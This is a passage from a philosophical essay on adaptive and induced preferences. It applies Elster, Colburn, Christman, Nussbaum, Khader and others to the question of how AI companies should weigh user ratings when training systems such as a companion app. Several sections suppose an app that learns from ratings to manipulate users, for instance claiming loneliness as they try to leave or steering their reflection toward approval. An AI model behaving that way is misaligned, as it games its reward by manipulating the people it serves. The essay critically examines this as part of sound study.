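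Rosati also objects that the full-information account identifies a person with her present motives, although she may hold ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu's thesis on Rosati's argument, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997), answers that ideals are among a person's motives too, so an informed self can take them into account. This answer helps someone who spends her evenings on the app but still believes she ought to be a better friend, but not someone whose months with the app also changed that ideal.

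These replies save a modest version of the view. Advising the woman requires only a fair comparison between a year with her friends and a year with the app, and she has lived some of both. It doesn't require someone who has lived every possible life. Her memories of her friends may have faded, or been soured by months of complaining about them to the app, but these ordinary difficulties don't prove that the comparison makes no sense.

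### Preferences that full information does not shift

Some people know the facts and still want to put themselves last. Superson (2005), in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests*, argues that the usual tests, which require full information and the absence of psychosis, do not exclude such desires. A wife whose parents taught her that her husband's wishes matter more than hers can learn every fact about her upbringing, her income and the lives of other women, and still prefer to defer to him, because her preference does not rest on a factual mistake.

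Sen and Williams observe in their introduction that someone under a severely oppressive regime may fail to desire freedom because she lacks the courage or the experience. An idealised version of her would have all the relevant experience, but it is less clear that information would make her brave.

Superson, drawing on Kant, proposes that we ask what the wife would want if she also appreciated her equal worth. That probably removes the slavish desire. But a belief in one's equal worth is a moral belief, so the designer would be giving the wife a value she does not hold and then calling the result her own preference. Even if I think she ought to hold it, and nearly everyone would agree, adding it weakens the claim that we are deciding from her own standpoint.

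Lemaire, by contrast, thinks it is a mistake to use idealised conditions, including conditions of autonomy, to erase or replace attitudes that people formed under oppression. A strict idealiser could also accept the wife's answer and say that respect sometimes means accepting what one deplores. The choice between Superson's addition and the strict view depends on whether one would rather risk imposing a value on the wife or leave the effects of her upbringing uncorrected.

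### The order in which the facts arrive

Another difficulty is that reflection takes time, and what someone learns early may affect how she responds to what she learns later. Her final judgements may therefore depend on the order in which she receives the information. According to Gwern, Loeb worried that judgements of what is good would keep changing as more information came in.

A toy model shows how. Suppose the woman's attitude lies on a scale from −1, where she wholly prefers her friends, to +1, where she wholly prefers the app, and that she starts at 0. One vivid memory, of the app talking her through a panic at three in the morning, pulls her towards +1. Another, of her friends making her laugh until she cried at dinner, pulls her towards −1. Each time she dwells on a memory, she moves half the remaining distance towards its end of the scale.

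| Order of the memories | After one round | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The panic, then the dinner | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| The dinner, then the panic | +0.25 | +0.33 |

She has the same memories in both rows, but she prefers her friends in one and the app in the other. Repetition, which Brandt relied on, widens the gap. This result assumes that each memory moves her by the same fraction, however many came before. If she gave every memory equal weight in a running average, she would finish at 0 in either order. Whether order matters therefore depends on how people actually reflect, which probably varies by person and topic.

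An idealiser can count a preference as idealised only if the person would reach it through every reasonable order of reflection. This is a sensible repair, but it leaves many close questions without an answer, and preferences about how to spend one's evenings are often close.

### Extrapolating for everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idealising view to AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal for what an extremely powerful AI system should aim at. His starting example resembles Ron's case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his request without getting him what he wants.

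Yudkowsky extends this from Fred's choice of box to humanity's values. The system would predict what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes agreed and it could predict them confidently. Where they diverged, it would mostly leave things alone. He also wanted the system to make these predictions in the way people would wish it to.

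The clause about being more the people we wish we were gives weight to endorsed preferences, so the smoker who wants to be rid of his craving would lose it in the extrapolation. The clause about growing up together complicates this. People who grow up together influence one another, so the extrapolation removes some induced preferences and creates others. Asking people which influences to include doesn't settle the matter, because past influences also shaped their answers.

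Gwern notes that the proposal resembles full-information theories of welfare, so objections to those theories may also apply to it. One of his readers replies that asking improved versions of ourselves which ethical theory to adopt differs from defining a good life by their verdicts. That distinction weakens Sobel's argument, since the system would not have to rank whole lives, but it does not weaken the worry about order. Nobody can carry out the extrapolation today, so a company deciding how to use ratings it has just collected needs a more modest method.

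### Asking people to reflect before a system learns from them

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) asked people to reflect and then built a reward model from what they said. They start from the psychological finding that people often construct their preferences about something new rather than already having them.

In the main study, 21 participants defined "respectful" behaviour for a blue figure that gathers apples on a small grid, where other figures own some of the orchards. The system chose a few varied scenes and prompted each participant to describe what was or wasn't respectful in them. A language model then guessed which features the participant was using and suggested others to consider. The participant replied, and could revisit the examples if their view had changed. Next, the participant answered a question about the scene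 for which the system's prediction was least certain. The final reward model was a language model given the whole conversation and used to judge new scenes for that participant.

Afterwards, participants labelled 50 scenes. The reflective reward models matched people's labels 68% of the time, against 59% for models built without the reflective dialogue, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. In a second study, nine participants judged dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm someone, and the figures were 65% and 53%. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own labels did better on the dilemmas, reaching 79%, but the reflective models needed only a few examples.

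The gain in accuracy is also ambiguous. Participants labelled the test scenes after the dialogue, so the reflective model was predicting judgements that the dialogue may have helped form. The interviews suggest that it did, since five of the 21 participants described rethinking their idea of respect because of alternatives the system offered. Blair and colleagues present this as refinement, and it may have been, but different alternatives might have led some of those participants to refine their views in another direction. The study did not test this.

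If someone holds a view of respect only because the system suggested it, that view is an induced preference, even if she endorses it. Reflecting to filter out induced preferences can therefore create new ones.

### Who guides the reflection

AI companies have started to use the idea without a formal procedure. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its model to behave, accepts forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may be happy never to learn to write it, but someone who has said she wants to become a better programmer probably would not endorse having it all done for her. When a user relies on Claude for emotional support, the model should provide it and also help her find support elsewhere.

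OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has since October 2025 included a section on respecting users' ties to other people, which discourages behaviour that could foster isolation or emotional reliance. A model can follow that rule without guessing what the user would say on reflection, though someone content with little company might resent it. Anthropic's test leaves more to the user, but during a conversation the model has to guess the user's considered view from a few messages.

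Asking her would be better than guessing, but whoever asks can steer the answer. Railton remarked in 1986 that instruments for sampling preferences, and even the act of reflecting on them, tend to change the preferences people express. He was thinking of accidental interference. The problem is more serious when a company rewards its app whenever users approve of it after reflection, because training then favours whatever sort of reflection ends in approval.

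Such an app could influence the answer without lying. In the toy model, it would only have to bring up the dinner before the panic. It could also report a fact as a dry statistic or as a moving story, and end the conversation when the answer was favourable. Brandt's ban on prestige, loaded language and rewards excludes flattery, but not a careful selection of true and relevant facts.

The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the app guide the reflection, and to keep the result out of the app's reward. The company could also vary the order of the questions and see whether the answer changes. No guide is neutral, and the woman's friends would steer her too, since they want her back. But she can hear several of them disagree, and nobody has trained them on thousands of earlier conversations to get a particular verdict. How well practical tests of endorsement work is a separate empirical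 question.

### The woman's considered answer

Each version of the view highlights something different in her case. Harsanyi would ask what she doesn't know. Perhaps her friends have stopped calling because they think she is avoiding them, or perhaps she has never heard that the company trains the app on her ratings. Harsanyi also thought that people want other people's actual love and respect, not merely the illusion of having them, so if she half believes that the app misses her, that belief needs examining.

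Brandt would have her recall such facts on many evenings, just as she reaches for her phone. Her preference might fade if it depends mostly on the app's compliments, but not if it depends on the help she got during a bad winter. Railton would ask what a fully informed version of her would want for her as she is now, lonely and out of practice with people. That version might want her to see her friends on Fridays and keep the app for the worst nights.

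On this view, the company should treat her present rating as provisional. If she still prefers the app after she has learned the facts, spent some time away from it and talked to people who don't profit from her answer, her preference counts in full, even though the app induced it. If she changes her mind, her considered preference should replace the rating. Until someone has asked her, the dataset should record her considered preference as unknown, and the company should not replace her rating with its own guess about what she would say.

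A considered rating would be a better training signal than a score at the end of a chat, provided that the app cannot influence the reflection. But if the app has changed the user's values deeply enough in the months before, she may learn every fact, think it over with her friends and still sincerely choose the app. Anyone who counts what people would want on reflection then has to accept her choice, however the app brought her to it.

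## The case for discounting preferences that were formed badly

Some philosophers would not accept the woman's sincere choice so readily. They think the history of a preference affects how much it should count, even if the person knows the facts and has thought about them calmly. If two people want the same thing equally strongly, one may still have a weaker claim to it because of how she came to want it.

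In the example of the hundred raters, a designer might want to keep votes that a briefing on arithmetic changed but discount votes that a compliment changed. To do that, the designer has to look at how the votes came about.

### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour grapes* (2016, the online edition of a chapter from his 1983 book), Elster uses the fable of the fox to criticize utilitarians, who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. The fox cannot reach the grapes, so he calls them sour and stops wanting them. Elster argues that a utilitarian would see no loss of welfare in keeping the grapes from him, since he thinks they are sour anyway. But the fox thinks this only because he was convinced he would never get them, which makes it hard to justify keeping them from him by pointing to his preferences.

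The argument is that an arrangement cannot be justified by preferences it produced, which requires no theory of the true self. Likewise, a company cannot cite its users' ratings as proof that its app is good for them if the app produced those ratings. The argument removes one reason for keeping the grapes from the fox, but it does not show that he would benefit from eating them now that he no longer wants them.

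Elster did not object to people deliberately changing what they want to fit what they can have. He called this character planning and thought it compatible with autonomy, which is roughly a person's capacity to govern her own life. Bruckner's injured runner could do this by admitting that he misses running and setting out to enjoy the pool, whereas the fox's preferences change without his awareness. Elster also noticed that planners tend to think better of what they can get, while the fox thinks worse of what he can't, often by more than he needs to.

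The runner and the fox both fit their wants to their options, so Elster had to explain why only the fox's change is a problem. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that he never did. The problem cannot be that the fox's change is unconscious, because hunger and the wish to sleep also arise without a conscious decision. Elster could not appeal to autonomy either, because he defined autonomy as whatever is left once we remove the desires that come from mechanisms like the fox's.

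### Causes that have to stay hidden

For Colburn, autonomy means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. A person decides for herself that something is valuable when she would judge it so on reflection, and when that reflection would be free of influences that make the decision not really hers. She need not actually have reflected. Colburn imagines a gifted pianist who becomes a cancer researcher without weighing the two careers, though she could have explained her choice if anyone had asked.

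Colburn worries about covert influences. An influence is covert if it would stop explaining a person's preference once she knew about it. In an example he takes from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. At the interval people want ice cream, and they suppose this is because ice cream is nice. If the manager told them about the frames, some would find their own reasons for wanting it and others would treat the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the frames alone would no longer explain a preference they sincerely hold. Similarly, the fox cannot go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that he believes it only because they hang too high.

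This distinguishes the fox from the runner, who knows why he swims. It also avoids discounting the many preferences whose causes people merely haven't noticed. A girl may not know that her father's humming gave her a taste for sea shanties, but she would still like them if she found out.

Colburn leaves open whether freedom from covert influence is enough for independence, and it probably isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* retells Benson's example of a student who does well and has plenty of friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look" and spends a lot of time and money on her hair and make-up. We can imagine that she has read all about how the fashion industry ties women's worth to their appearance, and that it still influences her.

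### Approving of a preference and of its history

Harry Frankfurt's influential 1970s account of autonomy has no requirement about how a desire was formed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Frankfurt thought that a person acts autonomously on a desire if she has a higher-order desire that endorses it, regardless of where the higher-order desire came from. The smoker's craving fails this test because he wishes he didn't have it, and the choir singer's love of Bach passes.

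A designer could apply Frankfurt's test using only the person's present attitudes. The usual objection is that a hypnotist could implant the endorsement along with the desire. Ordinary life can have a similar effect. The philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife who defers to her husband about clothes, guests and where they live, and who counts her own interests as less important than his. She seems to identify wholeheartedly with her deference, so Frankfurt's test gives no grounds for discounting it.

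John Christman proposed in 1991 that, roughly, a preference is a person's own if she would not reject it on learning how it formed, provided that nothing stops her from thinking clearly about it. The Encyclopedia raises the difficulty that someone may endorse a desire but not the way others forced it on him. A man whose father bullied him into practising the piano may hate how he learned but love to play. It would be perverse to discount his love of playing, so what matters is whether he rejects the preference, not whether he condemns his father.

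These accounts lead to different conclusions about the following three people. A cult deprives a recruit of sleep and outside company until she wants to give it her savings, and she is grateful. A choir school gives a girl a lasting love of Bach. A woman buys cosmetics from Pongo Peach, Crisp's example of a brand whose adverts play on an unconscious desire for adventure, but she says she just wants to look good.

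| | The recruit | The choir singer | The Pongo Peach buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the preference form behind her back? (Elster) | Largely | Largely | Yes |
| Does she approve of having it? (Frankfurt) | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Did its cause have to stay hidden? (Colburn) | Yes, on his reading | No | Yes |
| Would she reject it on learning its history? (Christman) | Probably, once she can think clearly | No | Depends on her |

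Elster's phrase, used alone as a test, would discount all three preferences, including the love of Bach, because children hardly notice a taste forming. Frankfurt would count all three, and only Colburn and Christman treat the school differently from the cult.

A value learner can discount badly formed preferences without first deciding whether Bach is better than pop. Schools shape children's preferences on purpose, and most people want them to. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how preferences change as people use AI, traces the practice to Aristotle, who thought that moral education should train desire through habit. A teacher can tell a class that singing every morning will probably make them love the music they sing, and it will probably still work. Crisp points out that an advert would be laughable if it openly told people to buy Pongo Peach because they have a sense of adventure.

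The cult example is harder for Colburn than his discussion suggests. He says that outsiders would explain the recruit's devotion by brainwashing, while she would say that she had seen the light. But she might agree that exhaustion opened her eyes and be glad that it did. She would then remain devoted even though she knew the cause. To discount her devotion, we need Christman's proviso about clear thinking, and somebody has to judge that a woman who hasn't slept properly for a month isn't thinking clearly. That judgement is easy to make about the recruit and much harder to make about Benson's student.

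### Whether adaptation is the fault

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2018) argues that if typical adaptive preferences are problematic, it cannot be because they are adaptive. He takes no stand on whether they are problematic.

An injured runner comes to prefer swimming, and a woman comes to prefer staying with a violent husband. Both preferences formed because the person's options shrank. If only hers troubles us, the shrinking of options cannot be the reason. Perhaps she has lost something good for anyone, as Martha Nussbaum and Serene Khader would say, or perhaps fear has clouded her thinking. Once we have identified that fault, the fact that she adapted seems to give us no further reason to discount her preference.

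The most direct reply, *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020), accepts that only some adaptive preferences are problematic and identifies their fault as a mistake in reasoning. Unavailability can be a good reason not to pursue an option, but it is no reason to think worse of the option's qualities. For example, a commuter cares more about a car's fuel efficiency than its elegant interior because she has a long drive to work. When she learns that she can't get the efficient car, she decides that interiors matter more. Her drive is still as long, so she had no reason to change the ranking. The fox makes the same sort of mistake about how the grapes taste. The runner doesn't, as long as he still thinks running is as good as it ever was.

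Dorsey could answer that a bad inference is bad whatever prompted it, so the reason to discount the preference is the mistake and not the adaptation. He seems right. But the historical view requires only that some fact about how a preference arose affects its weight, and a mistake made along the way is such a fact. Another buyer might prefer the elegant car just as strongly because she has moved closer to her office. The two women now rank the cars the same way, and we can tell which of them reasoned badly only from how they came to that ranking.

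The reply doesn't cover every case that worried Elster. A fox might simply stop wanting the grapes without telling himself anything about their taste. He would have made no mistake, but it would be odd to cite his indifference as a reason for fencing off the vine when the fence caused it. Dorsey might say that our complaint is then against whoever built the fence. That may well be so, and it suggests that we can learn more from a preference's history about whether someone wronged its holder than about whether she would benefit from getting what she now wants.

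### Approval that also has a history

Frankfurt, Colburn and Christman all rely on what a person thinks, or would think, about her own preference. That judgment depends on her other attitudes, which have histories too.

Marilyn Friedman gave the example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, and she disapproves of herself for feeling that way. If higher-order attitudes always determine what a person really wants, her wish to obey is authentic and her reluctance is not. Friedman thought it could easily be the other way round. Colburn adds that the woman's wish to be obedient might itself be a case of sour grapes, a response to how little her society offers independent women.

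Gary Watson raised the general problem in 1975. If a desire needs a higher-order endorsement to be mine, the endorsement seems to need one as well, and so on without end, so stopping anywhere looks arbitrary. Frankfurt replied that it isn't arbitrary to stop at a commitment the person makes without reservation, when she sees no reason to deliberate further. This fairly describes how people finish making up their minds. But Hill's wife also has no reservations, and thorough indoctrination produces the same kind of commitment.

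Others have given up the hierarchy and asked whether a person's attitudes are coherent. *The Desire Machine* makes a good objection to this test. Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted his other desires, and a person with no desires is perfectly coherent. An effective cult will also make a recruit's attitudes coherent.

Andrea Westlund's suggestion is more promising. She thinks a woman can freely accept norms that subordinate her if she is prepared to answer to other people for accepting them. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in relative seclusion and are expected to veil in public. The women acknowledge that the practice limits their education and mobility, but also point to the standing it gives them among other Muslim women. Being able to discuss the costs of such a preference suggests that a person isn't just repeating a lesson,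 although someone could be taught to give these answers too.

Every attitude has a cause, but a person can examine one influence using attitudes that it did not produce. The Pongo Peach buyer can judge the advert by ideas about money that she got from her mother. This works for influences that arrive late and affect a small part of someone's outlook. It doesn't help Hill's wife much if she learned deference as a small child, because she may have no relevant attitude that her upbringing didn't shape. A companion app that a woman downloads at thirty starts as a late and narrow influence, but it may not stay narrow if she talks to it every night.

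### Legitimate changes of value

The alignment researcher Nora Ammann has applied these ideas to AI. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, her series of posts, starts from the premises that people's values are malleable, that some changes in them are problematic while others aren't, and that AI systems can increasingly affect how values change. She concludes that such systems must neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

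Ammann thinks the legitimacy of a value change depends on how it came about, not on whether the new values are better. Her provisional criteria are how far the person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it while it is happening. She compares people who all end up loving jazz. One suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening until he appreciates it. Another joins a cult that uses coercion and drugs to make its members love jazz. Someone else becomes obsessed after a recommendation algorithm shows them one jazz video after another. Ammann thinks this last case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

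These criteria have a practical advantage over Colburn's and Christman's because a designer can act on them before anyone's preferences have changed, for instance by making it easy to leave a conversation. But being able to turn back cannot always be necessary. Having a child changes what most parents care about, and they can't undo it halfway, yet few people would call the change illegitimate. A free and reasonably informed decision to begin may sometimes be enough. The criteria would also rule out pressing a button that made everyone peaceful overnight. Some people may find that unacceptable, but an AI system that could change people's values whenever it judged the result to be good might make many other changes too.

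*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) also distinguishes permissible changes from manipulation, and recommends studying people's preferences about how their preferences change. A user could then say in advance which changes she would accept. For example, she might welcome an app that gets her interested in cooking but refuse one that makes her want to stay up later.

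Ammann's concern about preventing legitimate change applies to anyone who discounts preferences too freely. Suppose a woman tries living more quietly and decides, for reasons of her own, that it suits her. A system that treats every departure from her original preferences as damage will keep serving her old ones. This is *lock-in*, where a system holds to someone's preferences as it first learned them, even after they change.

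### A legal rule about techniques

European law has a similar rule. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of "materially distorting the behaviour" of one or more people. The ban applies only if the technique works by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's guidelines on interpreting it are not binding.

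The article restricts how a system may influence people's choices, and lists no forbidden purchases, opinions or tastes. For example, a company may not use deception to get a man to buy an insurance policy, but he may lawfully buy the same policy after an honest sales talk.

The Commission's first draft of the ban mentioned only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, European Parliament amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. This matters for systems that companies train on ratings, because they can learn manipulative behavior that nobody at the company chose.

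The rule requires significant harm, so it does not depend on process alone. It also concerns decisions rather than preferences. An app that slowly makes a woman less interested in her friends, without deceiving her or leading to any particular harmful decision, probably falls outside the rule.

### Weighting feedback by its history

Standard preference training gives every comparison the same weight. A designer who wanted history to matter could instead choose the reward scores that maximise

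Σ wᵢ log P(choice i)

Here P comes from the Bradley-Terry rule, and wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that decreases as the process behind choice i gets worse. The formula is easy to implement, but setting wᵢ is hard because it requires facts that a file of choices does not contain.

To apply Colburn's test, the company would have to record what the system told the person before she chose, and whether training had favoured those words because they raised earlier users' ratings. The record would have to include earlier conversations, since *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that shifts in moral judgement after short chatbot conversations persisted for 14 days. For Ammann's criteria, the company would also need to know whether the person could leave and what the system did when she tried. For Christman's test, someone would have to tell her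 how her preference arose and record her response.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in real life, includes criteria for telling when an AI has distorted someone's values. The user has to connect her discomfort to the AI's influence. A complaint that the chatbot made her think something was acceptable when that isn't who she is would count, but saying that she has been questioning her values lately would not, nor would regretting an action without mentioning that the AI influenced the value behind it. If her new position fits her deeper commitments, that is a sign of legitimate development. These criteria sensibly guard against false alarms, but they identify only people who have noticed the influence. They therefore miss anyone still under covert influence, which Colburn defines as influence that a person cannot notice while it still explains what she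 wants.

The company would also need the same person's answers at several times. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins et al., 2025) points out that a system should ideally follow legitimate changes in people's moral reasoning and ignore changes caused by things like wavering attention. A single rating can't show which kind of change has occurred.

Even with perfect records, a moderate discount may do very little, because most of the data comes after the influence begins. Suppose that in her first week the woman makes 10 comparisons between an evening with the app and an evening with her friends, and chooses her friends in 8 of them. Over the following months she makes 90 more and chooses the app in 80. With equal weights, the app leads by 82 to 18, a reward gap of ln(82/18) = 1.52. Halving the weight of the later comparisons reduces the gap only to ln(42/13) = 1.17. The app stays ahead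 until the weight falls below about 0.09. To change the outcome, the company would have to nearly ignore months of her choices, and it would need strong grounds for that.

A log that shows which sentences changed the woman's mind would also be an excellent guide to changing it again, and the company that holds the log stands to gain from doing so. Whether anyone can observe a preference forming well enough to fill in such a log is a separate question.

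### The woman's months with the app

Very different experiences with the app over the winter could have led to the woman's rating. In one case, the app helps her through some bad nights, never pretends to be a person and lets her go when she says goodbye. She would say she prefers it because of that help, and she would be right. Her preference is induced, but none of the tests gives the company a reason to discount it.

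In a less innocent version, the app learns in training to say it has been lonely just as users are about to leave, because this makes them stay longer. She stays, and thinks it is because the conversation is good. Crisp's question about Pongo Peach becomes whether she would still stay if the app added that it says this to everyone because it works. If the line would no longer work on her, the influence is covert and Colburn would discount the preference. Ammann would object too, because the app interferes just when she tries to change course. Only Frankfurt would count the preference, as long as she is happy to have it.

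The company should then give those ratings no weight in training. Any positive weight would reward the line about loneliness, and ratings that the line produced cannot show that it is good for her. The company should also stop using the line, tell her about it, and ask her again after some time away. If she still prefers the app, that preference should count from then on, because it now has a basis she knows about. The winter ratings should still stay out of the data.

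None of this entitles the company to overrule her this evening or to treat her ranking at sign-up as what she really wants.

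## The case for an outside standard of what is good for people

Suppose the woman passes every test so far. She knows how the company trained the app, nobody deceived her, and after much thought she is glad to prefer it. But she has nobody left who would notice if she fell ill. Anyone who judges by her wants, or by how she came to have them, has little reason to think anything has gone wrong. Philosophers who hold *objective-list theories* think she may still be badly off, because they believe health, friendship, knowledge and a few other things are good for people whether or not they want them.

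Someone who holds such a theory can still learn from what people want, but would also look at other evidence of what is good for them, much as a doctor listens to a patient who says she feels fine and still takes her blood pressure.

### Learning to want little

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thought satisfaction is a poor measure of how people are doing, because people in bad conditions get used to them. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes a 1985 passage in which he describes someone who is hungry, homeless and ill but scores high for happiness or fulfilled desires after learning to take pleasure in "small mercies". He also wrote that what seems possible affects "what we dare to desire".

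An aid agency that sent help to whoever had the smallest share of their wants satisfied would help a student who eats three times a day, and would also like to eat out on Fridays but can't afford it, before a labourer who eats once a day. The labourer has stopped hoping for more, so he already gets all the food he wants.

Elster objected to the way the fox stopped wanting the grapes. Sen's worry about the labourer doesn't depend on how he came to want less. The labourer would still be hungry if he had given up on a second meal deliberately and with a clear head.

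Sen also pointed to a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did. Sen doubted that the widows were healthier, given how Indian families treated widows. The survey alone cannot show how ill the widows were, and it covered health rather than wants, but it suggests that people's reports of their health can differ greatly from their actual condition.

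Baber would probably say that the labourer still wants the second meal and has merely stopped mentioning it, but that want would not appear in a dataset of choices and ratings.

### Nussbaum's list

Sen preferred to leave the choice of what to measure to public discussion, but Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of ten *central capabilities*, things a person should be able to do or be. They include living a life of normal length, being healthy, being safe from violence, forming attachments, planning one's own life, living with and for others, and playing. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, admits that the list conflicts with many people's preferences, including those of women who have not wanted some of these things for themselves. She thinks anyone who defends universal norms must accept this, because such norms always put some objects of desire above others.

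To limit the paternalism, she makes the capability the political goal and lets each person decide whether to use it. A government should make sure that people can eat, but someone with plenty of food may still fast. Likewise, everybody should be in a position to have friends, whether or not they choose to.

By this standard, we need to know whether the woman still has the capability, and her ratings would be the same either way. If her friends would be pleased to hear from her but she happily stays in, she still has it, and what she does with it is up to her. She has lost it, however content she is, if they have given up on her or if months of easy conversation have left her unable to cope with people who disagree with her.

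Nussbaum also argues against informed-desire tests. Harsanyi excluded sadistic preferences from his sum, but a sadist may be well informed, so the exclusion depends on a moral judgement rather than on any mistake by the sadist. Other theorists ask what people would want if they were free of intimidation and regarded one another as equals. These conditions, like Superson's addition of equal worth, reflect the theorist's own values, and Nussbaum thinks such theorists should say so.

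A strict idealiser, who adds no values and accepts the deferential wife's answer, avoids this criticism. But most people who favour informed-desire tests probably do so because they expect the wife to change her mind.

### A reason to start a conversation

Serene Khader, who writes about development work with poor women, thinks Nussbaum portrays such women too much as victims of their cultures. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of Khader's 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives her alternative definition of an adaptive preference. The preference is "inconsistent with basic flourishing", it formed in conditions that are bad for flourishing, and we believe the person might change it after examining it critically and experiencing better conditions. The conditions need not have caused the preference, and the person need not be irrational or lack autonomy.

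Because of the third condition, an outsider who calls a preference adaptive is predicting something about the person who holds it, and that person may prove the prediction wrong. Khader therefore wants aid workers to begin with only a vague and minimal idea of flourishing and to work out the details with the women concerned. Aid workers can use the standard as a reason to start talking with a woman, but not as a justification for deciding for her.

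Khader describes three mistakes that outsiders make, and a company could make all three about the companion app. The first, which Baber found in the accounts of Jayamma and Vasanti, is to take a choice made in a bad situation for the person's whole preference. The second is to overlook a forced trade-off, as with Khader's example of a woman who risks HIV by having unprotected sex because she might lose her husband's income and her physical safety if she refused. She cares about her health, but she cannot protect it without giving up something else she needs. The third is to confuse an unfamiliar way of living with a deprived one, when some people do well with one or two friends and a lot of quiet.

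Khader admits that some people will not prefer flourishing even after such a conversation, and that these are the difficult cases for her theory. The reviewer makes another criticism, which seems fair. When a woman makes a reasonable choice among terrible options, Khader would change the options and leave the preference alone. But then it isn't clear why we should call the preference adaptive, since nothing is wrong with it.

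### Contented people whom outsiders pity

The most serious objection to outside standards is that people with power have used them to dismiss lives they don't understand. Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and non-disabled people often explain this away as adaptation. *Disability and adaptive preference* (Barnes, 2009) examines this explanation, and Barnes later defended the view that a physical disability makes someone different but does not by itself make her worse off.

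She objects that this reasoning is circular. To call a blind man's contentment adaptive, we must already believe that blindness is bad for him, yet calling it adaptive discounts his testimony, which is some of the best evidence on that question. The same reasoning would also dismiss too much. A gay man in a hostile country would face fewer obstacles if he were straight, but if he says he is glad to be gay, few people would now dismiss that as an adaptive preference.

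Such mistakes have had serious consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being*, the assumption that disability makes people badly off has contributed to decisions to deny disabled infants life-saving treatment and to value disabled lives less when setting healthcare priorities.

Barnes's argument shows that contentment is evidence and that outsiders should not discard it merely because it surprises them, but it doesn't show that contentment is conclusive. The blind man knows what his own life is like, but if he has always been blind, he knows less about how it compares with a sighted one, just as sighted people know little about his. Some conditions are also bad on evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's attitude, such as the weight loss of Sen's labourer.

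Another reply is that people confuse two questions. Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, distinguishes preferences that are an unreliable guide to a person's own interests from those that are an unreliable guide to just policy. A wheelchair user may say that she doesn't mind the steps at the town hall because she never goes there. The town should still build a ramp, even if she is entirely right about her own life and there is nothing wrong with her reasoning. Terlazzo (2015), in *Adaptive preferences*, similarly separates accounts of well-being from political accounts meant to reduce oppression, though she thinks each can inform the other.

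Begon's distinction is useful in the case of the companion app. A company can owe its users honesty, or an easy way to leave, even if no one has shown that they are unhappy or confused.

### Whether an adaptive preference must be bad for its holder

Someone can accept an outside standard without thinking that the woman would now be better off without her preference. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad from another. Some experiences change people so much that what they have adapted to is now better for them than the alternative, even if another path might have been better for them before the change. Terlazzo thinks that this holds on all the most widely defended accounts of well-being, not only those based on wants.

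Suppose a girl loves the violin but her family can't pay for lessons. She becomes a carpenter and comes to love the work. At fifty she has skill, colleagues and a house she built herself, and a violin would add little to any of that. On almost any list of what is good for people, carpentry is now better for her. Even so, perhaps lessons would have been better for her at twelve, and perhaps someone should have paid for them.

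Terlazzo's argument makes it harder to infer that satisfying a preference is bad for someone from the fact that it formed in bad conditions, but it doesn't excuse whoever could have improved those conditions. The woman with the app may now get more from her quiet evenings than from an awkward dinner with people she hardly knows any more, and the company may still have served her badly.

### What belongs on the list

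People disagree about what belongs on a list of what is good for people and about how specific the list should be. Nussbaum's includes living with concern for animals and plants, which many would call admirable but hardly central. A monk and a trade unionist would rank solitude and political participation very differently. Heathwood doubts that friendship benefits a person who has no interest in it. It is also unclear whether critics of adaptive preferences have identified a fault that justifies setting those preferences aside. Breakey disputes the objections that Elster, Sen and Nussbaum raise, and points out that few critics want to ignore such preferences altogether.

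Defenders of a list can reply that the disagreement is mostly about borderline cases. Hardly anyone thinks that hunger, beatings or total isolation are as good as their opposites. Khader's minimal standard depends only on cases like these, which makes it easier to defend but less informative. An app that leaves its users without any human contact fails the standard, but it is much less clear whether one that takes up three evenings a week does.

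### Norms that suit an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an outside standard that doesn't require a list of what makes a life go well. They think an AI system should follow the norms that suit its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. The system would then use people's preferences as evidence of their values and of what they think an assistant should do, rather than aim to satisfy those preferences.

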